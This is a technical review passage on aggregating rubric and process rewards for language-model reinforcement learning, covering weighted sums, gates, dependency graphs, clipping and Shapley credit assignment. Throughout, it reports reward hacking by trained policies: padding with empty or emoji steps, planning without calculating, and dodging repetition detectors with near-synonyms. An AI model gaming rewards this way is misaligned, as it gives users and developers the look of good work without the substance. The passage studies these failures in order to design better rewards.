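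The table gives Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600, with *f* at about one half. The last column shows how many points block dropout added to independent dropout.

| Domain and model size | No dropout | Independent dropout | Change with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2% | 30.1% | +0.8 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2% | 26.2% | −1.1 and +2.8 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3% | 16.3% | +1.9 |
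| Science, 8B | 50.4% | 57.4% | +1.5 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6% | 43.7% | +1.8 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4% | 37.8% | +2.2 |

Most cells come from a single run of each method. The medical 4B model had two pairs of runs, and blocks helped in only one of them, so gains of 1 or 2 points could be chance. A small benefit is still plausible because the gains were consistent across the other five cells.

Neither kind of dropout corrects the double reward in the example. Averaged over many steps, independent dropout multiplies every criterion's contribution by 1 − *f*, so the liver warning still adds twice as much to the score as the allergy warning. Dropout makes rewards less predictable, which slows the policy in learning tricks that depend on one criterion. However, at 60% dropout, the medical 8B model scored slightly below the run without dropout.

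### When easy points replace vital ones

A weighted sum also lets a response make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones, even if no two criteria overlap. Aich and colleagues measured this in their 60 expert rubrics by asking five simulated experts which criteria were essential. On average, a response that failed only the essential criterion with the least weight kept 95% of the available score. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where weights could be compared with the simulated experts' judgments, criteria judged less essential tended to have higher weights.

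*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tracks the effect through training. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with detailed criteria. The checklist score is the model's score on each case's criteria. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria, written by physicians and held out of training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. All results except those for the untrained model are averages over three runs.

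| Reward | Appropriateness | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the sum raised the checklist score but cut appropriateness by more than half. Two LLM judges who compared pairs of responses without a rubric also preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum. Training had made answers four times as long, but shortening them by 42% barely helped, so length alone does not explain the damage. Ordinary training on RubricHub's example responses raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the prompts and example responses did not cause the damage either.

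In edits to 300 answers from the untrained model, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer that dropped its key recommendation but mentioned one more relevant medical term would therefore score higher.

### Gates and groups

A gate withholds the reward until the response meets the essential criteria. In Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, each criterion is either essential or additional, and the reward is

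$$R = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Each score *s*<sub>k</sub> can range from 0 to 1. The content gate closes, setting *m*<sub>content</sub> to 0, if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more earn only partial credit. The format gate closes for faults such as repetition loops.

If the example rubric marks the dose as essential, the answer with two warnings and no dose drops from 9 points to 0. This gate stops easy criteria from compensating for vital ones, but it doesn't address redundancy, since the liver warning still earns 6 points in any answer that gives the dose. The format gate catches a model stuck in a loop, which is far more severe repetition than one reworded warning.

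Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, on three datasets. Compared with rewarding only correct final answers, their method raised average accuracy over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The method also changed how the system checks criteria and rescales scores, so these gains do not isolate the effect of the gate.

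ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, instead divides the criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of a medical consultation. A group pays only if the response meets all of its criteria:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

*I*<sub>k</sub> is the set of criteria in group *k*, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the response meets criterion *i* or, for a penalty, avoids the fault. If the response meets each criterion independently with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, a small improvement on one criterion changes the expected reward by

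$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \ne i} p_j$$

An isolated point therefore earns little when the rest of its group is likely to fail, and the last missing point earns the group's full weight. ProRubric also rewrites each group as one description with a failure clause, a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care.

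If the dose and both liver criteria form one group and the allergy warning forms another, an answer that gives both warnings but omits the dose earns 3 points instead of 9. The duplicate criterion does not affect whether its group passes, because any answer that meets the liver criterion also meets the general one. But it still raises the group's weight from 7 to 10. Grouping therefore reduces compensation but only partly addresses redundancy.

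The table above supports changing how points are combined, but it does not show that credit must be all-or-nothing. Grouping the items in their original wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and giving one grade for the whole list did at least as well. Partial credit for each rewritten group scored 36.3, about the same as all-or-nothing credit.

ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, and remained less appropriate than that model's answers. The reward still adds up points across groups, so extra material can raise it. When the researchers added correct but unrequested material to the untrained model's answers, scores for avoiding redundancy fell by 25 to 38 points across four domains, while the ordinary weighted sum rose in all four.

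### Dependencies among criteria

In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) link criteria in a graph. A prerequisite link reduces credit for one criterion if the response fails another. For example, an answer gets less credit for citing evidence if the claim is false. An activation link makes a criterion count only when it is relevant. A penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives clinical advice.

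The judge first estimates the probability *p*<sub>i</sub> that each criterion holds. The method then adjusts it for the criteria that come before it in the graph, called its parents:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \big[\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big], \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i w_i \hat q_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

λ is the fraction of credit an item keeps when its parent fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link. With an activation link, if the judge is 90% sure that a disclaimer is missing but only 10% sure that the response gives clinical advice, the penalty counts at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of its full weight.

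In the example, making the dose a strong prerequisite for every warning would cut the score for the two warnings without a dose from 9 points to 1.8. The two liver criteria would still earn 6 points together when the dose is present, so the graph addresses compensation but not overlap.

An activation link could, however, handle caveats that the user has already read. The liver criterion could have a parent that holds only if no earlier reply contained the warning. The judge would then have to read the conversation, and the designer would have to allow reminders after enough time has passed.

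Lv and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores on benchmarks of health advice, writing and law, with three runs for each. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average score was 66.4 with the weighted sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with the graph. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9. Hard gates may have scored lowest because of judging errors, since one wrong verdict on a parent removes all the credit that depends on it.

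### Estimating quality from the verdicts

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability from right and wrong answers. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat each criterion as a test question and each response as a student. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, gives criterion *j* a difficulty *b*<sub>j</sub> and a discrimination *a*<sub>j</sub>, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. A response of quality *z* meets the criterion with probability

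$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j (z - b_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts, given a prior that favours values near zero:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \left\{ \sum_j \Big[ s_j \log P_j(z) + (1-s_j)\log\big(1-P_j(z)\big) \Big] - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2} \right\}$$

Two responses with the same number of points can therefore receive different rewards, depending on which criteria they meet.

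The formula assumes that verdicts on different criteria are independent once quality is known. Duplicate criteria violate this assumption, so the method counts the same evidence twice. With σ = 1, meeting a single criterion with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives an estimated quality of 0.51, and failing it gives −0.51. If the rubric lists the criterion twice, the estimates become 0.77 and −0.77. The gap between passing and failing grows by about half, whereas a plain sum would double it. The network that sets *a* and *b* receives the prompt and one criterion at a time, so it cannot directly discount a criterion because another repeats it.

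Yazdani and colleagues found that estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between verdicts in their data. Among the criteria with the most similar wording, the share of pairs that were still redundant after accounting for quality was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than expected by chance.

Qwen3.5 4B met an average of 75.1% of the criteria on four datasets when trained with the new reward, compared with 73.4% when trained with the weighted sum. The difference was −0.2 points for a smaller Qwen model and +0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, and each result comes from one training run. Typical answers were shorter with the new reward in every comparison. The percentages still measure how many criteria a response meets, and in the medical experiment that kind of measure rose while appropriateness fell.

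The same model can choose which criteria to judge. Using half the usual number of criteria, it scored within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with the full rubric, so training could skip many of the verdicts. However, the selection rule adds up the information from each criterion, so it could choose two near duplicates.

### Limits on what a point can earn

A judge can return a degree of confidence instead of yes or no. Fan and colleagues study scores of the form

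$$D = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

Such a score can again reward a repeat on a single criterion. Suppose *w* gives the liver criterion a score of 2, and adding *w′* makes the judge more confident and raises the score to 4. A sum of raw scores then adds 2 for the repeat. Converting the scores to probabilities reduces the gain to 0.10, from 0.88 to 0.98, because probabilities level off near 1. This saturation also hides real differences between confident judgments.

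Fan and colleagues look for a middle course. Their method estimates a typical low score *L* and a typical high score *U* from the responses to the same prompt, then limits every score to that range. In outline,

$$\tilde D = \min\big(U, \max(L, D)\big)$$

If *U* is 3, the repeat earns 1 instead of 2. The limit's original purpose was different: to stop one criterion with extreme scores from deciding the whole ranking. Another remedy, giving every criterion the same average gap between passing and failing responses, reduced the share of groups in perfect order from 75.3% to 70.3% with Mistral 7B as the judge. Of the methods compared, the limits produced the best rankings, and also the highest score on a writing benchmark when the result was used as a training reward.

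Clipping each criterion separately does not correct for overlap between criteria. The test of ranking accuracy does not correct for it either, because it defines the better response as the one that meets more criteria and counts duplicate criteria separately.

Gates, conjunctive groups and prerequisite links all make one criterion worth more when the response meets another. They treat criteria as complements, whereas the two liver criteria are substitutes. To remove the double payment, a designer could put a limit on each group *g* of overlapping criteria:

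$$R = \sum_g \min\Big(c_g,\; \sum_{i \in g} w_i s_i\Big)$$

Here *c*<sub>g</sub> is the value of the point that the group tests. With a limit of 3 for the liver group, *w* earns 3 points instead of 6, and an answer with the dose and the allergy warning again beats one with two warnings and no dose, by 7 points to 6. Setting the general criterion's weight to 1 would give a vague warning some credit and a specific one full credit. The rule depends on correct grouping. If the allergy warning were in the liver group, adding it to an answer that already had *w* would earn nothing.

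## Adding up scores for reasoning steps

A rubric has a fixed number of criteria, but a solution to a mathematics problem can have any number of steps. Reinforcement learning with a process reward model usually adds up the scores of all the steps. This total, called the return, can keep growing as the solution gets longer.

Suppose a user has taken three 500 mg paracetamol tablets today and asks how many more the daily limit allows. One response solves the problem in three steps: the limit is 4 × 2 = 8 tablets, the user has taken 3, and 8 − 3 leaves 5. The process reward model scores each step at 0.9, and the correct final answer earns a bonus of 5. A second response has ten steps along the lines of "The daily limit matters here", which score 0.8 each, and never gives an answer. The returns are

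$$\underbrace{3 \times 0.9 + 5}_{\text{solution}} = 7.7 \qquad\quad \underbrace{10 \times 0.8}_{\text{empty steps}} = 8.0$$

Doubling the bonus would put the solution ahead, but six more empty steps would reverse the order. A policy that can solve the problem does best by solving it and adding the ten empty steps, for a return of 15.7. On problems that it usually gets wrong, empty steps are a more reliable source of reward. Many algorithms discount later steps by a factor γ, which limits the total but doesn't remove the incentive to add empty steps. With γ = 0.95, an endless series of them is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.95) = 16.

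High scores for steps that add nothing are plausible because the training labels record whether a step is correct, not whether it helps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) produced such labels automatically. They had a language model complete each partial solution eight times and labeled the latest step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. A step that only restates an earlier one usually doesn't stop the model from reaching the right answer, so it tends to be labeled correct too.

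### Repeated steps in training

Gao and colleagues used their process reward model to train Qwen2 1.5B, a small open model. As in the example, they gave each step score a weight of 1 and a correct answer a weight of 5. The number of steps rose sharply, and accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, fell below its level before this training.

In one response, the policy had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. No step can score more than 1, so the return of 146.42 required well over 100 steps. The later scores were low but still positive, so each of those steps raised the total. To stop such repetition, the reward for a further repeat has to fall to zero or below.

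The researchers also edited a correct solution by hand. Adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" or repeating a middle step raised the summed score far above that of the original. Dividing the sum by the number of steps did not fully solve the problem, because enough copies of the final sentence still raised the average. If three steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95, their average is 0.85, and two more copies of the last step raise it to 0.89. Some kinds of repetition still raised the score when each step carried a penalty.

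Their first remedy, Clip, chooses a threshold η and replaces each step score *r*<sub>k</sub> with

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With η at 0.75, every step in the tablet example scores 0. The solution then scores 5 for its answer, and the empty response scores 0. Adding steps cannot raise the total, and steps below the threshold lower it.

The second remedy, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's own:

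$$r'_k = r_k - r_{k+1}$$

The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets 0. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total is the first step's score plus any bonus for the answer. In the example, the solution earns 5.9 and the empty response earns 0.8, no matter how many steps follow.

Delta removes the reward for length but still somewhat favors safe steps. In the training update, each step gets credit for its own score and the final answer, so a restatement that scores 0.95 can get more credit than a useful calculation that scores 0.85. Applying Clip first removes this difference if both scores exceed the threshold. The table shows accuracy on MATH when the model always chose its most probable next token.

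| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first pass through the training data because performance deteriorated later. The other trained models had five passes. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little to what the policy learned from the reward for correct answers alone. Across six models, using both Clip and Delta raised accuracy on randomly sampled solutions by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points compared with training on that reward alone.

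### The lowest score instead of the total

When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its worst step. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argued for doing the same during training. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had judged individual steps, and compared adding up its scores with using only the lowest one.

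The table shows one of their examples, a solution with three steps of general planning followed by six of calculation. A step's summed return is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Ignoring the baseline that the full method subtracts, training makes steps with positive returns more likely and those with negative returns less likely.

| Step | Score | Summed return | Return based on the minimum |
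|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, calculation | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, calculation | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, calculation | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, calculation | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, calculation | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, calculation | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When the scores are summed, training encourages all the planning and discourages all the calculation. Even step 4, which scored 0.90, has a negative return because errors follow it. The policy can avoid those losses by planning and then stopping.

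When trained with summed scores, Qwen2.5-Math 7B collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Its responses described how to solve problems without solving them. One trigonometry answer had seven steps with headings, ending with an instruction to add the results, but it never calculated a number.

The alternative gives every step up to and including the worst one, *w*, the worst step's score, and gives later steps nothing:

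$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

In the tablet example, leaving out the bonus for the answer, the solution is worth 0.9 and the ten empty steps are worth 0.8. An eleventh empty step changes nothing. In practice, the researchers approximate the minimum with a weighted sum that lets them keep the usual training code:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

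Steps with lower scores get more weight, and as *T* approaches 0 only the worst step counts. The table uses *T* = 1, while the main experiments used 0.1. At 0.1, a small incentive to repeat good steps remains. For two steps that score 0.5 and 0.9, the total is 0.507, and repeating the better step raises it to 0.514.

Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. It raised average accuracy to 49.3% without using any correct answers, compared with 48.3% for a reward based only on correct answers. Combining step scores with correct answers for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%. Most of this last gain comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. Two other base models also did better with the combination, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. All these figures come from the best version the researchers saved during each run.

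Using the minimum step score stops empty steps from adding up, but a response can still score well without solving the problem. By step 270, the policy trained only on step scores had begun to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step from the text so far, without information about whether anything will follow, so a harmless remark can score well. Also rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this.

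A policy can also earn reward by changing the number of steps. Cheng and colleagues split solutions into steps at blank lines. When they tried a baseline that happened to favour solutions with fewer steps, the policy stopped using blank lines and wrote each solution as one very long step.

### Scores conditioned on earlier steps

A third approach keeps the sum but changes what the step scores mean. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to estimate *h*<sub>t</sub>, the probability that step *t* takes the solution off course, given that every earlier step was sound. The solution leads to the right answer only if no step goes wrong, so the estimated probability of success after *T* steps is

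$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t)$$

The reward for each step is the logarithm of its factor, and the rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole product:

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log S$$

No probability exceeds 1, so no step can have a positive reward, and repetition can't raise the total. If each step of the tablet solution has a 5% chance of error, *S* is 0.95³ = 0.857. Adding ten empty steps, each with a 1% chance of error, reduces it to 0.775. If the model assigns no risk to restatements, *S* stays at 0.857.

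The training data mark whether each solution reached the right answer and, if not, where it first went wrong. For correct solutions, training raises *S*. For incorrect ones, it lowers *S* and raises the probability that the first error occurred at the marked step *z*, which is

$$h_z \prod_{t<z} (1 - h_t)$$

This ties the step scores to the outcome, but only as accurately as the model predicts it. If the model assigned a 1% risk to each of the ten empty steps and no risk to the missing answer, the empty response would have *S* = 0.904 and score higher than the real solution. To prevent this, the model has to assign a high risk to stopping without an answer.

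Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B against several reward models and measured repetition in the responses. Their repeat score is the share of two-word or three-word sequences, whichever share is larger, that had already appeared in the response. The score rose close to its maximum of 1 with an ordinary process reward model and with another that learns to rank steps. Rewards also rose, while accuracy fell. One response solved most of a problem about an arithmetic sequence, then repeated "Let's solve the first 9 terms" and finally just "Let". Training with conditional scores did not break down in this way.

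The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when training used no correct answers.

| Step scores | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model, summed | 36.9% |
| Minimum step score (Cheng and colleagues) | 42.2% |
| Conditional scores, summed | 48.5% |

A reward for correct answers alone gave 43.7%. The advantage of conditional scores is largest on AIME24, where they reached 43.3% compared with 26.6% for the minimum. AIME24 has only 30 problems, and adding a reward for correct answers to the conditional scores lowered the result to 33.3%, so chance probably affects these figures.

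A sum of negative rewards doesn't work by itself. When the researchers used the logarithm of an ordinary process reward model's scores, the policy's responses became very short and accuracy fell sharply. This would be expected if every step lowers the total and nothing in the scores represents success. However, responses also became shorter with the reward 1 − *h*<sub>t</sub>, which is never negative and should favour longer ones. The sign of the rewards therefore can't explain all the results.

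The repeat score would miss a solution that checks the same result several times in different words. Phrases such as "let's check" and "rethink" became more common during training with conditional scores, along with higher accuracy. Some of this checking may have helped, and some may have been redundant. (A later section covers search agents, whose rewards can depend on how much new information each step provides.)

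### Redundancy when only the answer counts

A reward for the final answer alone doesn't add up scores over steps, but it doesn't penalize length either, so more steps can increase the expected reward if they raise the chance of a correct answer.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, state a theorem about this incentive. In their model, a problem requires *K* successful steps. At each point, the policy can try to make progress, write something that makes none, or stop. Each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, strictly between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the policy has at least *K* successes when it stops and 0 otherwise, with no length penalty or limit. According to the theorem, no policy with a finite expected number of steps is optimal.

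The proof takes any policy that stops after a finite number of steps on average and changes it so that it keeps trying until it has *K* successes. The changed policy succeeds with probability 1. The original can fail at every attempt before it stops, so it succeeds with lower probability.

This argument works only if the policy cannot see whether its attempts have succeeded, an assumption the theorem does not state. A policy that could see this would stop at the *K*th success and always earn the full reward, so a finite policy can be optimal. It would need *K*/*p* attempts on average, which is six when *K* = 3 and *p* = 0.5.

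The theorem does describe a policy that can't check whether its answers are right. With the same values, ten attempts succeed 94.5% of the time and twenty succeed 99.98% of the time. The extra ten attempts are worth making if there is no penalty for them, but not if each carries a penalty of 0.01, because the total penalty of 0.10 exceeds the gain of about 0.055. Real models fall in between, since they can check some of their work but not all of it. A context limit or a length penalty also changes the optimum.

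To measure redundancy, Zhai and colleagues collected 1,880 correct solutions to mathematics problems from four reasoning models. They cut each solution off after its first step, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. If *k*\* is the smallest number of steps after which the answer was right, and *N* is the full number, the redundancy is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^{*}}{N}$$

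Average redundancy, the share of steps at the end of a solution that a model could have skipped and still produced the right answer, ranged from 61% to 93% across the four models and two benchmarks. On the hardest problems, it ranged from 46% to 85%. When GPT-4o mini read the shortened solutions and gave the answer instead, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%.

These figures don't show that the removed steps repeated earlier ones. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, a single step was enough for at least half of the solutions. The study did not test answers with no reasoning, so some models may have been able to answer those problems from the start. The measure also relies on knowing the correct answer. A model that reaches that answer early may still need later steps to find out that the answer is right.

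The researchers also deleted one step at a time. Removing any given step changed the answer in fewer than 9% of cases for every model and benchmark. This test can understate how much the steps matter, because if two steps make the same point, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting both might change it.

Models trained with different methods all had high redundancy, which fits the explanation that rewards allow redundancy when they ignore length. The study doesn't establish the cause, because it did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without a length penalty. The experiments with image questions described earlier come closer to such a test. In those experiments, rewarding correct answers increased repetition, and penalizing repetition and other faults reversed the increase.

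### What penalties for repetition cost

When a reward encourages repetition, a penalty can reduce it, but a solution sometimes needs to restate a result. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested two penalties while training small models to answer questions about a supplied text. When the final answer was correct, each sentence of reasoning earned 1 if the text supported it and −1 if not. This scoring encouraged accurate sentences that added nothing.

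The first penalty, for repeated wording, counts the same kind of sequences as the repeat score above. Once the repeated share passes a threshold, the reward falls in proportion to it. The second penalty compares the meaning of sentences, using vectors to find the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the text supports the new sentence, the reward for that sentence becomes

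$$\max(0,\; 1 - 0.2\,L)$$

*L* is the number of sentences so far, including the new one, that closely match the same earlier sentence. The first close repeat earns 0.8, the second earns 0.6, and the fifth earns nothing. Gradual rewording could avoid the lower rewards, because if each version most resembles the one just before it, *L* is always 1 and every version earns 0.8.

The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average results on five sets of questions. Accuracy measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer, and an answer is faithful if a judge finds that the text supports it.

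| Penalties | Accuracy | Faithful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 62.3% | 79.8% |
| Sentence similarity only | 54.7% | 74.1% |
| Repeated wording only | 61.1% | 77.9% |

The penalties improved accuracy in these experiments, and the penalty on wording had a much larger effect, apparently because it prevented loops. But the answers were in the supplied text, so the models may have had less need to restate intermediate results than they would in a long calculation. In the experiments with image questions, the penalties slightly lowered average accuracy on other benchmarks.

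A penalty can also fail because the policy learns to repeat itself differently. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues combined doubled step scores with a reward for correct answers. Very repetitive solutions with correct answers began to appear at training step 361, and training collapsed four steps later. The researchers then withheld the reward for correct answers from solutions that a program flagged as highly repetitive. This helped little, because the program looked for identical stretches of text, and the policy learned to repeat points with near-synonyms.

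Stopping at the first sign of repetition can reduce accuracy far more. Zhai and colleagues cut off solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number. The rule removed 68% of the words but lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%. DeepSeek-R1 often restates an intermediate result just before the final calculation, and the rule treated that restatement as the answer.

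## Dividing one score among the parts of a response

A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately. Other methods start with one score for the whole response and give each part a share. Researchers call the problem of finding these shares credit assignment.

### Three ways to divide seven points

Under coverage, the paracetamol answer is worth 7 points: 4 for the dose *d* and 3 for the liver warning, which *w* and *w′* both give.

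**Order of appearance** gives each sentence the value it adds to the sentences before it. The shares are 4, 3 and 0.

**Leave-one-out** gives each sentence the number of points the finished answer would lose without it. Deleting *d* lowers the score by 4 points. Deleting either warning doesn't change the score because the other one remains. The shares are 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 4 instead of 7.

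The **Shapley value**, from the theory of cooperative games, averages a sentence's marginal contribution over every order in which the sentences could arrive. For a set *N* of *n* sentences, the share of sentence *s* is

$$\varphi_s = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{s\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n-|A|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(A \cup \{s\}) - F(A)\big]$$

Three sentences have six possible orders. In three of them *w* comes before *w′* and adds 3, and in the other three it comes after and adds 0, so its share is the average, 1.5. The same holds for *w′*. Sentence *d* adds 4 in every order, so its share is 4.

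The table compares these shares with those for a plain sum.

| Rule | Coverage, total 7 | Sum, total 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of appearance | 4, 3, 0 | 4, 3, 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 3 |
| Shapley value | 4, 1.5, 1.5 | 4, 3, 3 |

Leave-one-out gives neither warning any credit because it tests only one deletion at a time. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this when labeling the steps of agents in simulated household and shopping tasks. It goes through a successful run from the start and tests deleting each step together with all the steps already found redundant. In the paracetamol answer, this procedure would label *w* redundant because *w′* still gives the warning. It would then test *w′* with *w* already gone and keep *w′*, so one warning always survives, but it is the later one.

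### Credit for a sentence that repeats an earlier one

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients, which make an action more likely when the reward that follows it is higher than expected. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) explains that an action can affect only later rewards, so there is no point in crediting it with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its introductory course, proves that actions should not be reinforced for past rewards.

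Order of appearance suits this kind of training. If each sentence receives the value it adds, the rewards from sentence *i* onwards add up to

$$\sum_{j=i}^{n}\big[F(s_1 \dots s_j) - F(s_1 \dots s_{j-1})\big] = F(s_1 \dots s_n) - F(s_1 \dots s_{i-1})$$

This is the final value minus the value of the text before sentence *i*. For *w′* it is 7 − 7 = 0, so the policy has no incentive to repeat the warning. The subtracted term depends only on text written before sentence *i*, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. Mesnard and colleagues call such a term a baseline.

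Shapley shares don't fit this scheme, because later text can change the share of an earlier sentence. If the answer stops after *w*, *d* gets 4 and *w* gets 3. If it adds *w′*, *w* and *w′* get 1.5 each. An update that ignores the shares of earlier sentences therefore counts the 1.5 that *w′* gets but not the 1.5 that *w* loses. The table compares adding *w′* with stopping, once the policy has written *d* and *w*.

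| Reward | Later reward if it adds *w′* | Later reward if it stops | Apparent gain | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the end | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of appearance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

With *k* copies of the warning, each has a Shapley share of 3/*k*. The third copy therefore appears to gain 1 point and the fourth 0.75. The incentive to add another copy shrinks but never disappears, though a modest penalty for reading time would outweigh it.

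With leave-one-out, a repeat does reduce the total, but the loss falls on the first warning, which earns 3 points if the answer stops there and 0 if the policy repeats it. If the policy repeats the warning two times out of three, the first warning earns 1 point on average. Training then weakens the incentive to give the warning at all and does not directly discourage the repeat.

Similar problems arise in markets for data. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers offer identical data and each has a Shapley share of one half. If one offers a second copy, that seller's share rises to two thirds, although the buyer gains nothing. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the total value is submodular and copies add nothing to it, a participant who makes one copy never loses under the Shapley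 value and may gain. In the paper's example, the participant's total payment rises from 2 to 7/3, whereas under leave-one-out neither copy earns anything.

A data seller gains at another seller's expense. In an answer, the same policy writes both warnings, so repeating the warning would bring the policy no gain if the update counted both shares of the score.

Equal shares are easier to justify when the parts are written independently, since none of them could have taken the others into account. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a reward among several candidate answers. If the policy can read the earlier candidates while it writes a new one, the objection about repeated sentences applies to repeated candidates as well.

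Credit can also come from a direct comparison. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) returns an agent to an earlier decision and has it choose differently and then finish the task. The alternative depends only on what came before the decision. Stopping instead of writing *w′* also leads to 7 points, so the credit for *w′* is 0. The credit for *w* depends on how often the agent would give the warning later if it skipped *w*. If it would do so in its next sentence 80% of the time, it would average 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.4 points, and the credit for *w* would be only 0.6.

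### Scores for unfinished text

To divide a learned score by order of appearance, a developer needs a score for every unfinished version of the response. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes these scores from an ordinary reward model, reading its output after each token and giving that token the change since the previous one. The shares add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. Because the prompt's score is the same for every response, subtracting it does not change the best policy. On a question-answering task, three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters earned higher scores when trained with this reward than with a single score at the end.

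The result is surprising because Nikulkov found that ordinary reward models output mostly noise in the middle of a response, but this noise does not favour the wrong tokens on average if training counts all later rewards in full. Each token's credit is then the final score minus the running score before that token. The running score serves only as a baseline, so noise in it just makes training less steady.

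Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling, trains the running scores to be informative. It adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. Let *r*<sub>k</sub> be the output after token *k*, and *r*<sub>K</sub> the output after the last token. Then

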